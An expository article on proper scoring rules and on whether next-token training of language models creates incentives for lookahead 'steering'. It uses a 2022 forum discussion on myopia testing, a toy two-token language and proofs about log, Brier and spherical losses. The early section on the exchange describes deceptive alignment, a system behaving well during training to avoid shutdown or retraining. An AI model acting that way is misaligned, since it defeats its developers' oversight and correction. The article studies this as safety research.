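# Proper scoring rules and whether next-token prediction differs from lookahead prediction in language models

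## The claim and the assumptions behind it

A language model is a computer program that assigns probabilities to text. It predicts text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word, using the preceding tokens as context. For any context, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability. These probabilities add up to 1 and form the next-token distribution. After the context "The capital of France is", a good model puts most of the probability on "Paris" and spreads the rest over words such as "a" and "located".

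To generate longer text, software picks a token from this distribution, adds it to the context and runs the model again. Researchers in AI safety disagree about whether training on next tokens also creates an incentive for a model to look further ahead and favour a token because of what would come after it. There is a short argument that it does not, based on the theory of proper scoring rules. These rules grade probability forecasts so that a forecaster does best by reporting the true probabilities.

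### Training on fixed text

Developers first train a language model on a large collection of existing text. At each position in a passage, the model outputs a probability distribution over the next token, and the training procedure compares that distribution with the token that actually comes next. The usual measure is the log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the actual token. With natural logarithms, the loss is 0.69 for a probability of 0.5, 2.30 for a probability of 0.1, and zero for a probability of 1. The procedure then adjusts the model's parameters to lower the loss, repeating this over a very large number of passages.

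Every context in this procedure comes from the real passage, an arrangement called teacher forcing. Suppose the passage is "the cat sat" and the model, after "the", gives "dog" a probability of 0.9. Its loss on "cat" is high, but it still predicts the next word from "the cat" rather than "the dog". A prediction affects the loss at its own position but has no effect on which contexts come later.

### From single tokens to whole continuations

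A continuation is a run of several tokens that follows a context, and the joint distribution gives the probability of every possible continuation. The chain rule of probability connects it to next-token distributions. For a context c and a continuation of m tokens,

P(x₁, x₂, …, xₘ | c) = P(x₁ | c) × P(x₂ | c, x₁) × … × P(xₘ | c, x₁, …, xₘ₋₁).

Each factor on the right is a next-token probability whose context includes the earlier tokens of the continuation. The rule follows from the definition of conditional probability and assumes nothing about language. Any next-token predictor therefore implies a joint distribution, even if no one computes it or the probabilities are inaccurate.

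To show this, suppose that every text in a language has exactly two tokens. The first is A with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.4. The second is x, y or z with equal probability after A, and always c after B.

| Text | Probability of first token | Probability of second token, given the first | Probability of the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ax | 0.6 | 1/3 | 0.2 |
| Ay | 0.6 | 1/3 | 0.2 |
| Az | 0.6 | 1/3 | 0.2 |
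| Bc | 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 |

A is the more probable first token, but the most probable text begins with B. The second token is also harder to predict after A than after B. A forecaster who knows the language perfectly has a log loss of 1.10 on the second token after A, because the best prediction is one third for each of x, y and z, but has no loss after B.

It seems that a model trained to minimize its loss over both tokens might give B a probability above 0.4 in order to reach the easy second token more often. That would be steering, which means giving a token extra probability because what would follow it is easier to predict or better rewarded. The argument is about whether this kind of steering could ever lower the model's loss.

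### The exchange of 2022

The argument comes from the comments under a 2022 post on LessWrong, an online forum on rationality and AI. The post's two authors wanted to test language models for myopia. A myopic system, in this literature, considers how best to answer the question in front of it and ignores longer-term consequences. Safety researchers find myopia attractive because a myopic system would have no reason to behave well now for the sake of a later gain. The two authors thought that deceptive alignment probably requires a system that isn't myopic. In deceptive alignment, a system with aims of its own acts as its developers wish during training so that they don't shut it down or retrain it.

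They adapted the idea to language models in terms of loss. They defined a myopic model as one that produces each token using what it has learned for minimising the loss on that token alone. A non-myopic model can accept a higher loss on the next token if this lowers the total over several tokens. They saw no obvious incentive for this trade-off in ordinary next-token training, but expected it in models tuned with feedback on whole responses. Their experiment looked for steering in models tuned after the initial training.

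They also sketched what non-myopia would look like in a model without such tuning. In their example, the word "this" occurs 10,000 times in the training text. It is followed by an ordinary English word 9,999 times, and once by a strange token and then a long string of the letter "a". A model that output the strange token after "this" would seem to be doing so to reach the string of a's, which is very easy to predict.

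A commenter objected to the definition. Here Xₙ is the nth token and X₍<ₙ₎ is everything before it. A model that minimises a proper loss on the next token predicts P(Xₙ | X₍<ₙ₎), and one that minimises a proper loss on the whole run from token n to token n+m predicts P(Xₙ, …, Xₙ₊ₘ | X₍<ₙ₎). P is the same distribution in both cases, so greedy prediction, which minimises the loss on the next token alone, does not differ from lookahead prediction, which minimises the loss on the whole continuation. The commenter offered this as a rough argument and acknowledged that it might have holes.

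In the two-token language, the greedy forecaster reports 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B. The lookahead forecaster reports 0.2 for each of the three texts that begin with A and 0.4 for the one that begins with B. The three 0.2s add up to 0.6, so both forecasters give the same probabilities for the first token.

The commenter used "non-myopic" differently, for a model that gives something up now to gain benefits in later episodes, where an episode is a separate run of the model. Such a model would break an assumption behind the design of these systems, that completions are independent of one another given the training data and the prompt. The post describes the absence of such trade-offs as per-episode myopia, a known variety, but treats it as too narrow to be the only one. It focuses on myopia from one token to the next because this seemed easier to verify. A tester would need to detect only that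 a model optimises over several steps, not how far ahead it optimises. The argument about proper losses concerns only this token-to-token version, since it compares forecasts within a single text.

### Three uses of the word "greedy"

Much of the confusion around the claim comes from the word "greedy". The commenter uses it to describe an objective that measures the loss on one token rather than on a run of tokens.

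Engineers also use "greedy" to describe a way of generating text from a trained model. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable next token. In the two-token language, it picks A and then x, y or z, which produces a text with probability 0.2, although Bc has probability 0.4. This can happen even when the model's probabilities are exactly right, because it results from the rule for picking tokens. The claim that greedy and lookahead prediction coincide does not cover that rule.

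"It only predicts the next token" is also used more loosely to mean that the model does no thinking about anything later. The definition of myopia does not imply this. Kinniment, who co-wrote the post, pointed out in the same thread that a myopic model minimises only the loss on the next token, but can be very good at modelling later tokens if that helps reduce this loss. *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, makes a more general version of this argument. It attributes the emphasis on next-token prediction to a confusion of levels and compares the case with the human brain. Evolution optimised the human genome for survival and reproduction, and at one level the brain predicts the next piece of sensory data, yet few people would conclude that humans cannot think about next year. The analogy does not establish that any particular model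 plans, but it does show why the training objective alone cannot settle whether one does.

### The argument in premises

The comment was only a few sentences long and left some of its assumptions unstated. Written out, the argument needs three.

**Premise 1:** A strictly proper loss scores each next-token prediction.

**Premise 2:** The text that supplies the contexts and the correct answers does not depend on the model's predictions.

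**Premise 3:** The model reaches the minimum of the expected loss in every context that can occur.

**Conclusion:** The model's next-token predictions, multiplied together, give the best forecast of any continuation. A model trained with lookahead could not improve on it.

A loss is strictly proper if its expected value is lowest only when the predicted probabilities are the true ones. The commenter wrote "proper", which is slightly weaker, because a proper loss can have the same expected value for a false prediction as for the true one. The argument requires a strictly proper loss, and the log loss is one. The "true" probability of a token here is how often it follows a context in the source of the training text, so a false sentence has a high true probability if people often write it.

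The second premise is missing from the comment, though the argument depends heavily on it. Teacher forcing makes the premise true in ordinary training. A model could raise the probability of the strange token after "this" from one in ten thousand to one half, but the training text would still contain the string of a's only once in ten thousand cases. The model's loss would rise in the other 9,999. A participant in *goal oriented cognition in a single forward pass*, a later LessWrong discussion, made a similar point about scoring a model on several tokens at once. The real text stays the same, so a model that predicts "aaaaaa" gets the answer wrong. Such a string may be easy to continue once it has started, but it is unlikely to follow the opening of a story.

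When predictions affect the text, the loss no longer rewards matching a fixed set of true probabilities. If giving B a higher probability made B more common, a model's predictions could change the distribution of text it was scored on.

The commenter's word "minimises" implies the third premise. The premise has to hold in every context that can occur, because the chain rule multiplies predictions from different contexts and an error in any one of them affects the product. Suppose a model gets the first token exactly right but, after A, gives x a probability of 0.5 and y and z 0.25 each. Its implied probability is then 0.3 for Ax, instead of the true 0.2, and 0.15 each for Ay and Az. The premise need not hold in contexts that never occur. No text in the two-token language begins with c, so a model may predict anything after an initial c, and the product is still zero as long as the model gives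 c zero probability as the first token.

No actual model fully satisfies this premise, because models have limited capacity and learn from a limited amount of text. The conclusion therefore describes an ideal predictor, and how much of it applies to actual models is a separate question.

The conclusion still allows an ideal predictor to behave in ways that look like steering. Another commenter on the 2022 post imagined a prompt that introduces a dialogue in which the AI never says anything offensive. A competent next-token predictor will then give a low probability to a harmless token that would normally lead into an offensive sentence. That low probability is the true one, because the description is part of the context and dialogues with that description rarely contain the token. The argument excludes steering in the sense of a departure from the true probabilities, and avoiding a later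 offensive sentence is not enough to show such a departure.

### What to call the failures

The commenter also claimed that if a model is not minimising a proper loss, its output can deviate from a probability forecast in many ways, and it would be surprising if "non-myopic" were an especially useful description of them. This second claim is a judgement about vocabulary that does not follow from the three premises, and someone could accept the first claim but reject this one.

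This has some merit, because the same output can have different causes. Suppose a model gives B a probability of 0.5 in the two-token language. It may do so because B leads to the easy token c, or because the model's loss favours evenly spread forecasts, regardless of c. The word "non-myopic" fits only the first explanation.

But the two explanations lead to different predictions. If we change the language so that three equally likely tokens follow B, as they follow A, but keep the first-token probabilities the same, then a model that favoured B because its second token was easy to predict should return to a probability of 0.4 for B after retraining, while a model whose loss favours even spreads should stay at 0.5. So "non-myopic" can describe a specific kind of failure, one that depends on what comes later. The commenter seems right that it is a poor name for improper losses in general,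 but is probably too quick to dismiss it for training in which a reward arrives only at the end of a response.

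## Proper scoring rules: losses that reward true probabilities

The argument's first premise is that a strictly proper loss scores each next-token prediction. The theory of such losses began with weather forecasting. A forecast such as "60% chance of rain" is hard to grade because neither outcome proves it wrong. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, Brier (1950), of the US Weather Bureau, wrote that forecast verification had been controversial for more than half a century, and that one of the main difficulties was agreeing on a scale of goodness. He proposed the quadratic score now called the Brier score. According to a review by Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, Brier was the first to look for a score that a dishonest forecaster couldn't "play".

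The logarithmic score dates back at least to Good's *Rational Decisions* (1952, reprinted 1992), which suggested a way to encourage people to make accurate probability estimates. John McCarthy addressed the problem in a 1956 paper. In a later letter, McCarthy (1981) recalled that he had imagined paying a weatherman according to the probabilities he gave and the weather that followed, and that the first difficulty was getting him to reveal his actual probabilities. Waghmare and Ziegel credit the 1956 paper with the first clear statement of what statisticians now call propriety or properness.

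### Proper and strictly proper

A scoring rule is a function that takes a forecast and an outcome and returns a number. Some authors treat the number as a reward and others as a penalty, but the two differ only in sign. Language-model training uses a penalty, or loss, so lower scores are better.

Number the possible outcomes 1 to m. Let q₁, …, qₘ be their true probabilities and p₁, …, pₘ the reported ones, and write L(p, i) for the loss when outcome i occurs. The expected loss is the average over outcomes, weighted by their true probabilities:

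L(p, q) = q₁L(p, 1) + q₂L(p, 2) + … + qₘL(p, m).

The rule is **proper** if L(q, q) ≤ L(p, q) for every p and q, so no report has a lower expected loss than the truth. It is **strictly proper** if equality holds only when p = q, so every false report has a higher expected loss than the truth.

Proper scoring rules reward true probabilities only on average. A forecaster who exaggerates the chance of rain will score better than an honest one on every day that it rains, but over time she loses more on the dry days than she gains on the wet ones.

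Training also averages the loss over many contexts. Waghmare and Ziegel give a theorem showing that, if the rule is strictly proper, this average reaches its minimum only when the forecast matches the true probabilities in every context, apart from contexts that have probability zero.

### The log, Brier and spherical losses

Three strictly proper losses appear most often in the literature:

- Log loss: L(p, i) = −ln pᵢ
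- Brier loss: L(p, i) = Σⱼ (δᵢⱼ − pⱼ)², where δᵢⱼ is 1 if j = i and 0 otherwise
- Spherical loss: L(p, i) = 1 − pᵢ / √(Σⱼ pⱼ²)

The Brier loss is the sum of the squared differences between the forecast and a list with a 1 for the outcome that occurred and a 0 for every other outcome. The spherical loss divides the probability of the outcome that occurred by the length of the forecast as a vector in m dimensions, then subtracts the result from 1. The 1 only keeps the loss from being negative, since adding a constant doesn't change which forecast is best.

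In the two-token language, the first token is A with probability 0.6. A forecaster who reports 0.9 for A has a log loss of 0.105 nats (the unit when using natural logarithms) if A occurs and 2.303 nats if B occurs, so her expected log loss is 0.6 × 0.105 + 0.4 × 2.303 = 0.984 nats. Her Brier loss is 0.02 if A occurs and 1.62 if B occurs, so her expected Brier loss is 0.66.

| Reported probability of A | Expected log loss | Expected Brier loss | Expected spherical loss |
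|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.50 | 0.293 |
| 0.6 (true) | 0.673 | 0.48 | 0.279 |
| 0.9 | 0.984 | 0.66 | 0.359 |
| 1 | infinite | 0.80 | 0.400 |

The true report has the lowest loss in every column, though it is still above zero.

**Proof for the log loss.** Subtract the expected loss of the true report from that of any other report p. The difference is

L(p, q) − L(q, q) = Σᵢ qᵢ ln(qᵢ / pᵢ).

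This is the KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence, the extra expected log loss from using p in place of q. To show that it is never negative, use the fact that ln t ≤ t − 1 for every positive t, with equality only at t = 1. Put t = pᵢ / qᵢ, multiply by qᵢ and add up over the outcomes with qᵢ above zero:

Σᵢ qᵢ ln(pᵢ / qᵢ) ≤ Σᵢ (pᵢ − qᵢ) ≤ 0.

The left side is minus the KL divergence, so the divergence is zero or more. It is zero only if pᵢ = qᵢ for each of these outcomes. Their reported probabilities then add up to 1, so every other outcome has a reported probability of zero and p = q. If p gives zero probability to an outcome that can happen, the expected loss is infinite and the inequality still holds. For the report of 0.9, the divergence is 0.984 − 0.673 = 0.311.

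**Proof for the Brier loss.** Take one term of the sum at a time. Outcome j occurs with probability qⱼ, so the expected value of its squared difference is

qⱼ(1 − pⱼ)² + (1 − qⱼ)pⱼ² = (pⱼ − qⱼ)² + qⱼ(1 − qⱼ).

The reported probability qⱼ affects only the term (pⱼ − qⱼ)², which is zero when qⱼ = pⱼ and positive otherwise. Reporting 0.9 when the true probability is 0.6 gives an error of 0.3 on each of the two outcomes, which adds 2 × 0.09 = 0.18 to the unavoidable loss of 0.48.

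For a given p, the expected spherical loss depends only on the angle between the vectors p and q, and is lowest when they point in the same direction. Because the probabilities in each vector add up to 1, this happens only when q equals p.

### Two scores that fall short

A simpler rule, the linear score, scores a forecaster by the probability she gave to whatever happened. In the two-token language, an honest forecaster expects a score of 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52. If she claims to be certain of A, she expects 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.60. The linear score is therefore improper, and a forecaster maximizes her expected score by putting all the probability on the most likely outcome.

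The Brier loss combines the linear score with a correction. It expands to 1 − 2pᵢ + Σⱼ pⱼ², where 2pᵢ is twice the linear reward and Σⱼ pⱼ² is a penalty that grows as the forecast becomes more concentrated. The penalty is 0.52 for the honest report and 1 for false certainty, and this difference more than cancels the gain from exaggerating.

Accuracy is proper but not strictly proper. It gives a reward of 1 if the outcome with the highest reported probability occurs and 0 if it doesn't, splitting the reward when outcomes tie for the highest probability. If the true probability of A is 0.6, reports of 0.6, 0.9 and 1 for A all have an expected accuracy of 0.6. No report has a higher expected accuracy than the true one, but some false reports match it.

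This is why the argument requires a strictly proper scoring rule. A model could report 0.9 for A and then 0.5 for x after A, and still have the highest possible accuracy at both positions. But its implied probability for the text Ax would be 0.45, while the true probability is 0.2.

Meteorologists often rescale a forecaster's average score against that of a baseline, such as the historical frequency of rain, and call the result a skill score. Gneiting and Raftery (2005) point out in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* that skill scores of this form are generally improper, even when the underlying score is proper.

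### The general form

There are infinitely many proper scores, and the same kind of graph can describe all of them. For two outcomes, the horizontal axis is q, the true probability of outcome A, from 0 to 1. The vertical axis is the expected loss of a forecaster who reports q. For the Brier loss, the graph is the curve 2q(1 − q), which is zero at both ends and peaks at 0.5 in the middle.

If the report stays at 0.9 while the true probability q varies, the expected loss is a straight line, because it is a weighted average of two fixed numbers, 1.62 when B occurs and 0.02 when A occurs. The line touches the hill at q = 0.9, where the report equals the true probability, and lies above it everywhere else. At q = 0.6 the line is at 0.66 and the hill is at 0.48, as in the table.

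A loss is proper when, for every report, the line touches the curve where the report is true and never passes below it. Only a concave curve, one that never bends upwards, allows this. Conversely, any concave curve gives a proper loss. The losses for a report of p are the heights of the two ends of the tangent line at p. If the curve has no straight stretches, each line touches it only once and the loss is strictly proper.

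Subtracting the two weaker scores from 1 turns them into losses that fit the same picture. For accuracy, the curve is a tent with its peak at q = 0.5. Reports of 0.6 and 0.9 share one line, which runs along the side of the tent. The linear score has the same curve as the Brier loss, but some of its lines pass below the curve. At q = 0.6, the line for a report of 1 is at 0.40, while the curve is at 0.48.

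When the score is a reward, the picture turns upside down and the curve is convex. Gneiting and Raftery state the result in this form, building on work by McCarthy and the statistician Leonard Savage. Leaving aside some technical conditions on infinite values, a score for m outcomes is proper exactly when there is a convex function G with

S(p, i) = G(p) − Σⱼ G′ⱼ(p)pⱼ + G′ᵢ(p),

and strictly proper exactly when G is strictly convex. S is the reward, G(p) is the expected reward of an honest forecaster when p is true, and G′ⱼ is the slope of G in the direction of outcome j. The choice G(p) = Σⱼ pⱼ ln pⱼ produces the log score, and G(p) = Σⱼ pⱼ² − 1 produces the Brier score.

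### Why the log loss is the only local one

A loss is local if it depends only on the probability given to the outcome that occurred. The log loss is local, but the Brier and spherical losses are not, because both contain the sum Σⱼ pⱼ² over all outcomes. With three or more outcomes, the log loss is the only smooth local loss that is strictly proper, apart from changes of scale and added constants. José Bernardo published a proof of this in 1979.

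Suppose the loss when outcome i occurs is s(pᵢ) for some smooth function s, so the expected loss is Σᵢ qᵢ s(pᵢ). At the minimum, moving a tiny amount of probability from outcome j to outcome i doesn't change the expected loss to first order, so qᵢ s′(pᵢ) = qⱼ s′(pⱼ). A proper loss has its minimum at p = q, so qᵢ s′(qᵢ) = qⱼ s′(qⱼ) for every pair of outcomes.

With at least three outcomes, qᵢ and qⱼ can vary separately, because the other outcomes take up the remaining probability. The product t × s′(t) must then have the same value, −c, for every probability t, so s′(t) = −c/t, and s(t) is −c ln t plus a constant. With only two outcomes, qⱼ is always 1 − qᵢ, so the condition is much weaker. The two-outcome Brier loss, which can be written as 2(1 − pᵢ)², satisfies it.

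For a language model, the outcomes are the tokens in its vocabulary, which may number tens of thousands. Suppose the model gave a probability of 0.2 to the token that comes next. The log loss is 1.61 however the model spread the other 0.8. The Brier loss is 1.28 if all of it went to one wrong token and 0.72 if eight wrong tokens got 0.1 each. Wrong tokens still affect the log loss indirectly, because any probability they receive is unavailable to the right one. If a wrong token gets too much probability, some other token gets too little, and the log loss is higher whenever that other token occurs.

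Locality saves little computation when predicting a single token, because the model computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary anyway. It saves far more on whole continuations, because a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁵ continuations of ten tokens, and no computer could add up their squared probabilities one by one. *Language Generation with Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (Shao, Meng and colleagues, 2024) avoids this sum by applying the Brier and spherical scores to each token separately.

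They trained models for translation and summarisation this way and reported substantial improvements in the generated text. They also tried the method on two larger language models, LLaMA-7B and LLaMA-13B, but only for instruction tuning, a short later stage in which a model learns from example instructions and responses. These experiments therefore don't show how well a large model would do if trained with these losses from the start. *Continued Training of Continuous Language Flows with Token Identity Squared Supervision* (2026) later applied a squared score to continuous language flows, a different kind of text generator.

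### Imperfect forecasts

Under a strictly proper scoring rule, reporting the true probability gives the best expected score, but strict properness doesn't determine which of two false reports is better. Suppose the true probability of A is still 0.6, and one forecaster reports 0.9 while another reports 0.25.

| Reported probability of A | Expected log loss | Expected Brier loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.984 | 0.66 |
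| 0.25 | 0.947 | 0.725 |

The report of 0.9 is better by the Brier loss, since it is closer to the true probability. The report of 0.25 is better by the log loss, even though it makes B the favourite, because the log loss heavily penalises the other forecaster for giving B only 0.1. More data won't resolve the disagreement, since these are already the exact expected losses. Waghmare and Ziegel conclude that evaluators must choose a score to suit the purpose of the forecast. The choice also matters in training, where two models that cannot reach the true probabilities may learn different false ones if their developers use different losses, even when both losses are strictly proper.

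Proper scoring rules also differ in how heavily they penalize a false report. Shao and colleagues give an example with 100 possible labels, where the target probability is 0.901 for one label and 0.001 for each of the other 99. A model that assigns probability 1 to the first label has an infinite expected log loss. Measured as rewards, its expected Brier score is 0.8020 out of a possible 0.8119, and its expected spherical score is 0.9010 out of a possible 0.9011. They found that training with a score that penalizes this error so lightly could leave a model with too little incentive to learn the small probabilities, so they added a logarithmic term for labels whose probability had fallen too low.

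## Why optimal next-token predictions fix the distribution of whole continuations

Strict propriety makes the true probabilities the best forecast of a single outcome. The next step is to show that a model with the lowest possible loss on each next token also gives the best forecast of the whole continuation. The proof is short for the log loss, because the loss on a continuation is the sum of the losses on its tokens.

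### Adding up the log loss

As before, p stands for the model's probabilities and q for the true ones. By the chain rule, the model's probability for a continuation is the product of its next-token probabilities, and the logarithm of a product is a sum of logarithms:

−ln p(x₁, …, xₘ) = −ln p(x₁) − ln p(x₂ | x₁) − … − ln p(xₘ | x₁, …, xₘ₋₁).

The left side is the log loss on the whole continuation, treated as one outcome. The right side is the sum of the log losses on the individual tokens, each predicted with the real earlier tokens as context, as in teacher forcing. The two sides are equal for every text and every forecast.

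In the two-token language, a forecaster who reports the true probabilities has a log loss of 1.609 nats on each text that begins with A and 0.916 on Bc. Her expected loss is 0.6 × 1.609 + 0.4 × 0.916 = 1.332 nats. Adding the expected losses token by token gives the same total: 0.673 on the first token, plus 1.099 on the second in the 60% of cases where the first is A, or 0.673 + 0.659 = 1.332.

Lookahead training could also mean scoring the model's joint forecast of the next three tokens at every position in a passage. If the model makes that forecast by multiplying its next-token probabilities, each token's loss counts three times, except for the first two tokens of the passage, which appear in fewer forecasts.

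### Adding up the KL divergence

The KL divergence adds up in a similar way. Write h for a context and q(h) for the probability that the text reaches it. For any one continuation, ln(q/p) splits into one term per token, since both probabilities are products. Now average over continuations. A fraction q(h) of them pass through h, and within that fraction the next token follows q(· | h), the true distribution in that context. The terms at h therefore average to the divergence between the true and the predicted next-token distributions there. Adding up over all contexts gives

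KL(q ‖ p) = Σₕ q(h) × KL(q(· | h) ‖ p(· | h)).

Suppose a model gives A a probability of 0.9 and, after A, gives x 0.5 and y and z 0.25 each. Its divergence is 0.311 on the first token and 0.057 on the second token after A. Weighting the second divergence by A's true probability, 0.6, gives a total of 0.311 + 0.6 × 0.057 = 0.345. Calculating the divergence directly from the model's probabilities for the four texts (0.45, 0.225, 0.225 and 0.1) gives the same total.

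The weights q(h) are the true frequencies of the contexts. The model's probabilities appear only inside the divergences, so its prediction in one context can't make another context rarer. The model therefore can't reduce its expected loss by steering towards B. If it raises the probability of B from 0.4 to 0.5, its expected loss on the first token rises from 0.673 to 0.693. Its expected loss on the second token stays at 0.659, because the text still begins with A 60% of the time, so the total rises to 1.352. The total would appear to fall, to 0.693 + 0.5 × 1.099 = 1.242, only if we weighted the second token's loss by the model's own probability of A. That weighting would be correct for text the model wrote itself, but the argument's second premise excludes such text.

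Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025), in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, use the formula to estimate the divergence between two models when it can't be computed exactly because there are infinitely many possible texts. The common method samples texts from one model and averages ln(q/p) over them. This estimate is correct on average but noisy, and it can be negative even though the divergence cannot. In the example above, a single sampled text gives −0.81 if it is Ax and 1.39 if it is Bc. Amini and colleagues instead compute the exact divergence between the two next-token distributions at each position of the sampled text and add these up. A sampled text then gives 0.37 if it begins with A and 0.31 if it is Bc, much closer to the true 0.345. They prove that this estimate is also correct on average and never has a higher variance than the common one.

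### Any strictly proper loss

For other losses, the loss on a continuation is generally not the sum of the losses on its tokens. But a weaker result holds for all of them: **if the loss on each next token is strictly proper, the sum of these losses is a strictly proper loss for the continuation.**

**Proof.** Let L be the loss on a single token. By the same grouping of continuations as above, the expected total is

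Σₕ q(h) × L(p(· | h), q(· | h)).

For any context h that can occur, meaning q(h) > 0, strict propriety implies that the term for h is lowest only when p(· | h) = q(· | h). Changing the prediction in one context doesn't change the weights or the terms for other contexts, so all the terms can be minimized together. The total is therefore lowest exactly when the model's predictions match q in every context that can occur.

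It remains to show that the model then gives every continuation its true probability. If a continuation can occur, so can every context along the way, and the two products agree factor by factor. If it cannot occur, find the first token in it that makes it impossible. The context before that token can occur, so the model's prediction there is true and gives the token a probability of zero. The whole product is then zero, as it should be. ∎

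The continuations need not all have the same length. Developers usually mark the end of a text with a special token, and the model predicts that token like any other.

The proof also holds if each position uses a different strictly proper loss, with any positive weights on those losses. If a developer multiplied the loss on the second token by ten, the best probability for B would still be 0.4. But the proof assumes that the prediction in each context can be set separately. A real model computes all its predictions with one set of parameters, so improving its prediction in one context can make its prediction in another less accurate.

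### Two ways to count the Brier loss

The general result shows that the same forecasts minimize both the per-token loss and the whole-text loss, but it doesn't make the two losses equal. In the two-token language, an honest forecaster has an expected Brier loss of 0.48 on the first token. Her expected loss on the second token is 1 − 3 × (1/3)² = 0.667 after A and zero after B, so her total expected loss over both tokens is 0.48 + 0.6 × 0.667 = 0.88. If each text is scored as a single outcome, her expected loss is 1 − (0.2² + 0.2² + 0.2² + 0.4²) = 0.72.

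*A short characterization of relative entropy* (Leinster, 2017) gives a formula that explains the gap. It covers a family of entropies that includes an honest forecaster's expected log loss and expected Brier loss. The log loss weights the second token's share by the probability of its context, while the Brier loss on whole texts weights it by that probability squared. The second token after A therefore has a weight of 0.36 instead of 0.6, which makes the expected Brier loss on whole texts 0.48 + 0.36 × 0.667 = 0.72.

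Both ways of counting have their minimum at the true probabilities, but they can rank two false forecasts differently. Suppose one forecaster gives A a probability of 0.75 and is otherwise right. Another gives the correct probabilities for the first token but, after B, gives c only 0.75 and x the remaining 0.25.

| Forecast | Log loss, either way | Brier loss, summed over tokens | Brier loss, whole texts |
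|---|---|---|---|
| True probabilities | 1.332 | 0.880 | 0.72 |
| 0.75 for A | 1.386 | 0.925 | 0.75 |
| 0.75 for c after B | 1.447 | 0.930 | 0.74 |

The forecaster who is wrong about A does better when the Brier loss is summed over tokens and worse when it applies to whole texts. So with the Brier loss, greedy and lookahead training lead an ideal model to the same probabilities but could lead a limited model to different ones. With the log loss, the two objectives are identical, so they favor the same probabilities even for a limited model.

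The summed Brier loss even depends on the order of prediction. The chain rule works in any order, as a commenter noted in *steering behaviour testing for non myopia in language models*, the 2022 discussion in which the claim appeared. The commenter also wondered whether a different order might be easier to learn. A forecaster in the two-token language could predict the second token first, with probabilities of 0.2 for x, y and z and 0.4 for c. Once she learns the second token, the first is certain. Her knowledge of the language is unchanged and her log loss is still 1.332, but her summed Brier loss falls from 0.88 to 0.72.

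Leinster also proves that only the log loss adds up this way. Any measure of divergence that obeys the addition formula for the KL divergence is a constant multiple of the KL divergence, provided it is zero between identical distributions, does not depend on how the outcomes are labelled and satisfies a mild smoothness condition. In the central step, a text is certain, and the model gives its first token a probability of α and its second a probability of β. The divergence for the whole text depends on αβ, and by the addition formula it is also the sum of a part for α and a part for β. Apart from irregular functions that the smoothness condition excludes, only multiples of the logarithm turn products into sums.

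### Training with other scores

Because the result holds for strictly proper losses in general, Shao and colleagues (2024) could train models with the Brier and spherical losses on each token and still aim at the true probabilities of whole texts. They tested the models mainly on translating English into German and French and on summarising news articles. They scored translations with BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation, and summaries with ROUGE, which measures overlap with a reference summary.

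When Shao and colleagues trained models from scratch, the models trained with the log loss learned fastest and did best on all three tasks. The spherical loss came second and the Brier loss last. The losses share a minimum, but evidently that doesn't make them equally good for training. They suggest that the log loss gives larger corrections early in training. They also note that their training settings came from earlier work with the log loss, which may have put the other two at a disadvantage.

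The improvements came when they used the other losses only for the last stage of training. For the smaller models, they went back to an earlier checkpoint and continued from there with the new loss, so the total number of training steps stayed the same. For the LLaMA models, the last stage was instruction tuning.

| Test | Log loss in the last stage | Brier loss | Spherical loss |
|---|---|---|---|
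| English to German (BLEU) | 27.61 | 28.01 | 28.07 |
| English to French (BLEU) | 41.92 | 42.50 | 42.09 |
| News summaries (ROUGE-1) | 39.72 | 40.20 | 40.20 |
| LLaMA-7B, average of four translation tasks (BLEU) | 17.6 | 20.9 | 21.0 |
| LLaMA-13B, the same four tasks (BLEU) | 20.7 | 22.4 | 22.1 |
| LLaMA-7B, news summaries (ROUGE-1) | 28.66 | 32.15 | 30.89 |

These numbers measure the quality of finished text, which the researchers produced with beam search, a method that looks for a highly probable text instead of sampling one. Higher numbers therefore don't show that the probabilities became more accurate. During the last stage of training on English to German, using either the Brier or the spherical loss improved the Brier score, the spherical score and BLEU, but the log score became significantly worse. The model moved closer to the truth by one strictly proper measure and further away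 by another, like the forecasters in the earlier table.

Several of the same researchers later applied the Brier score to runs of tokens as single outcomes. *Continuous Autoregressive Language Models* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that compresses a chunk of tokens, typically four, into a list of numbers and predicts the next list. The model can generate samples but cannot compute their probabilities. However, the sum of squared probabilities in the Brier score equals the chance that two independent samples from the model are identical. The researchers therefore draw two samples, add a point for each one that matches the real text, and subtract a point if the two match each other. The average result is the Brier score, with no need to sum over every possible continuation. In the two-token language, two independently drawn texts match with probability 0.28, so a perfect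 model scores 0.28 + 0.28 − 0.28 = 0.28 on average. Subtracting this from 1 gives the loss of 0.72.

An index combining the scores for runs of one to four tokens had a correlation of −0.966 with log loss across a range of ordinary language models and stages of training. The correlation is negative because better models have a higher index and a lower loss. So the choice of score may matter little when comparing models that differ widely in overall quality. This doesn't conflict with the earlier fine-tuning result, in which the scores diverged within a single model.

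### What "the same distribution" means

The 2022 comment describes greedy and lookahead prediction as using the same distribution P. This is wrong if P means the model's output in one context, because a probability of 0.6 for A doesn't determine what follows A. Another language could have the same first-token probabilities but always put x after A, which would give the text Ax a probability of 0.6 instead of 0.2.

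The claim is correct if P refers to the whole predictor, the function that gives a next-token distribution for every context. Counting shows why. With a vocabulary of three tokens, there are nine possible two-token continuations, and since their probabilities add up to 1, it takes eight numbers to specify them. A single next-token distribution supplies only two, but the predictor gives one distribution for the starting point and one for each of the three possible first tokens, which makes eight numbers in total. For a vocabulary of V tokens and continuations of length m, both counts are Vᵐ − 1.

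Blondel, Sander and colleagues (2025) show in *Autoregressive Language Models are Secretly Energy-Based Models* how to convert between next-token distributions and the joint distribution over whole texts. Multiplying the next-token probabilities along a text gives its probability. In the other direction, the probability of a beginning is the sum of the probabilities of all texts that share it, and dividing this by the probability of the same beginning without its last token gives the next-token probability of that token. In the two-token language, Ax has probability 0.2 and the three texts that start with A total 0.6, so the probability of x after A is 0.2/0.6 = 1/3. Blondel and colleagues show that this conversion pairs each joint distribution with exactly one predictor, provided that every possible text has a probability above zero.

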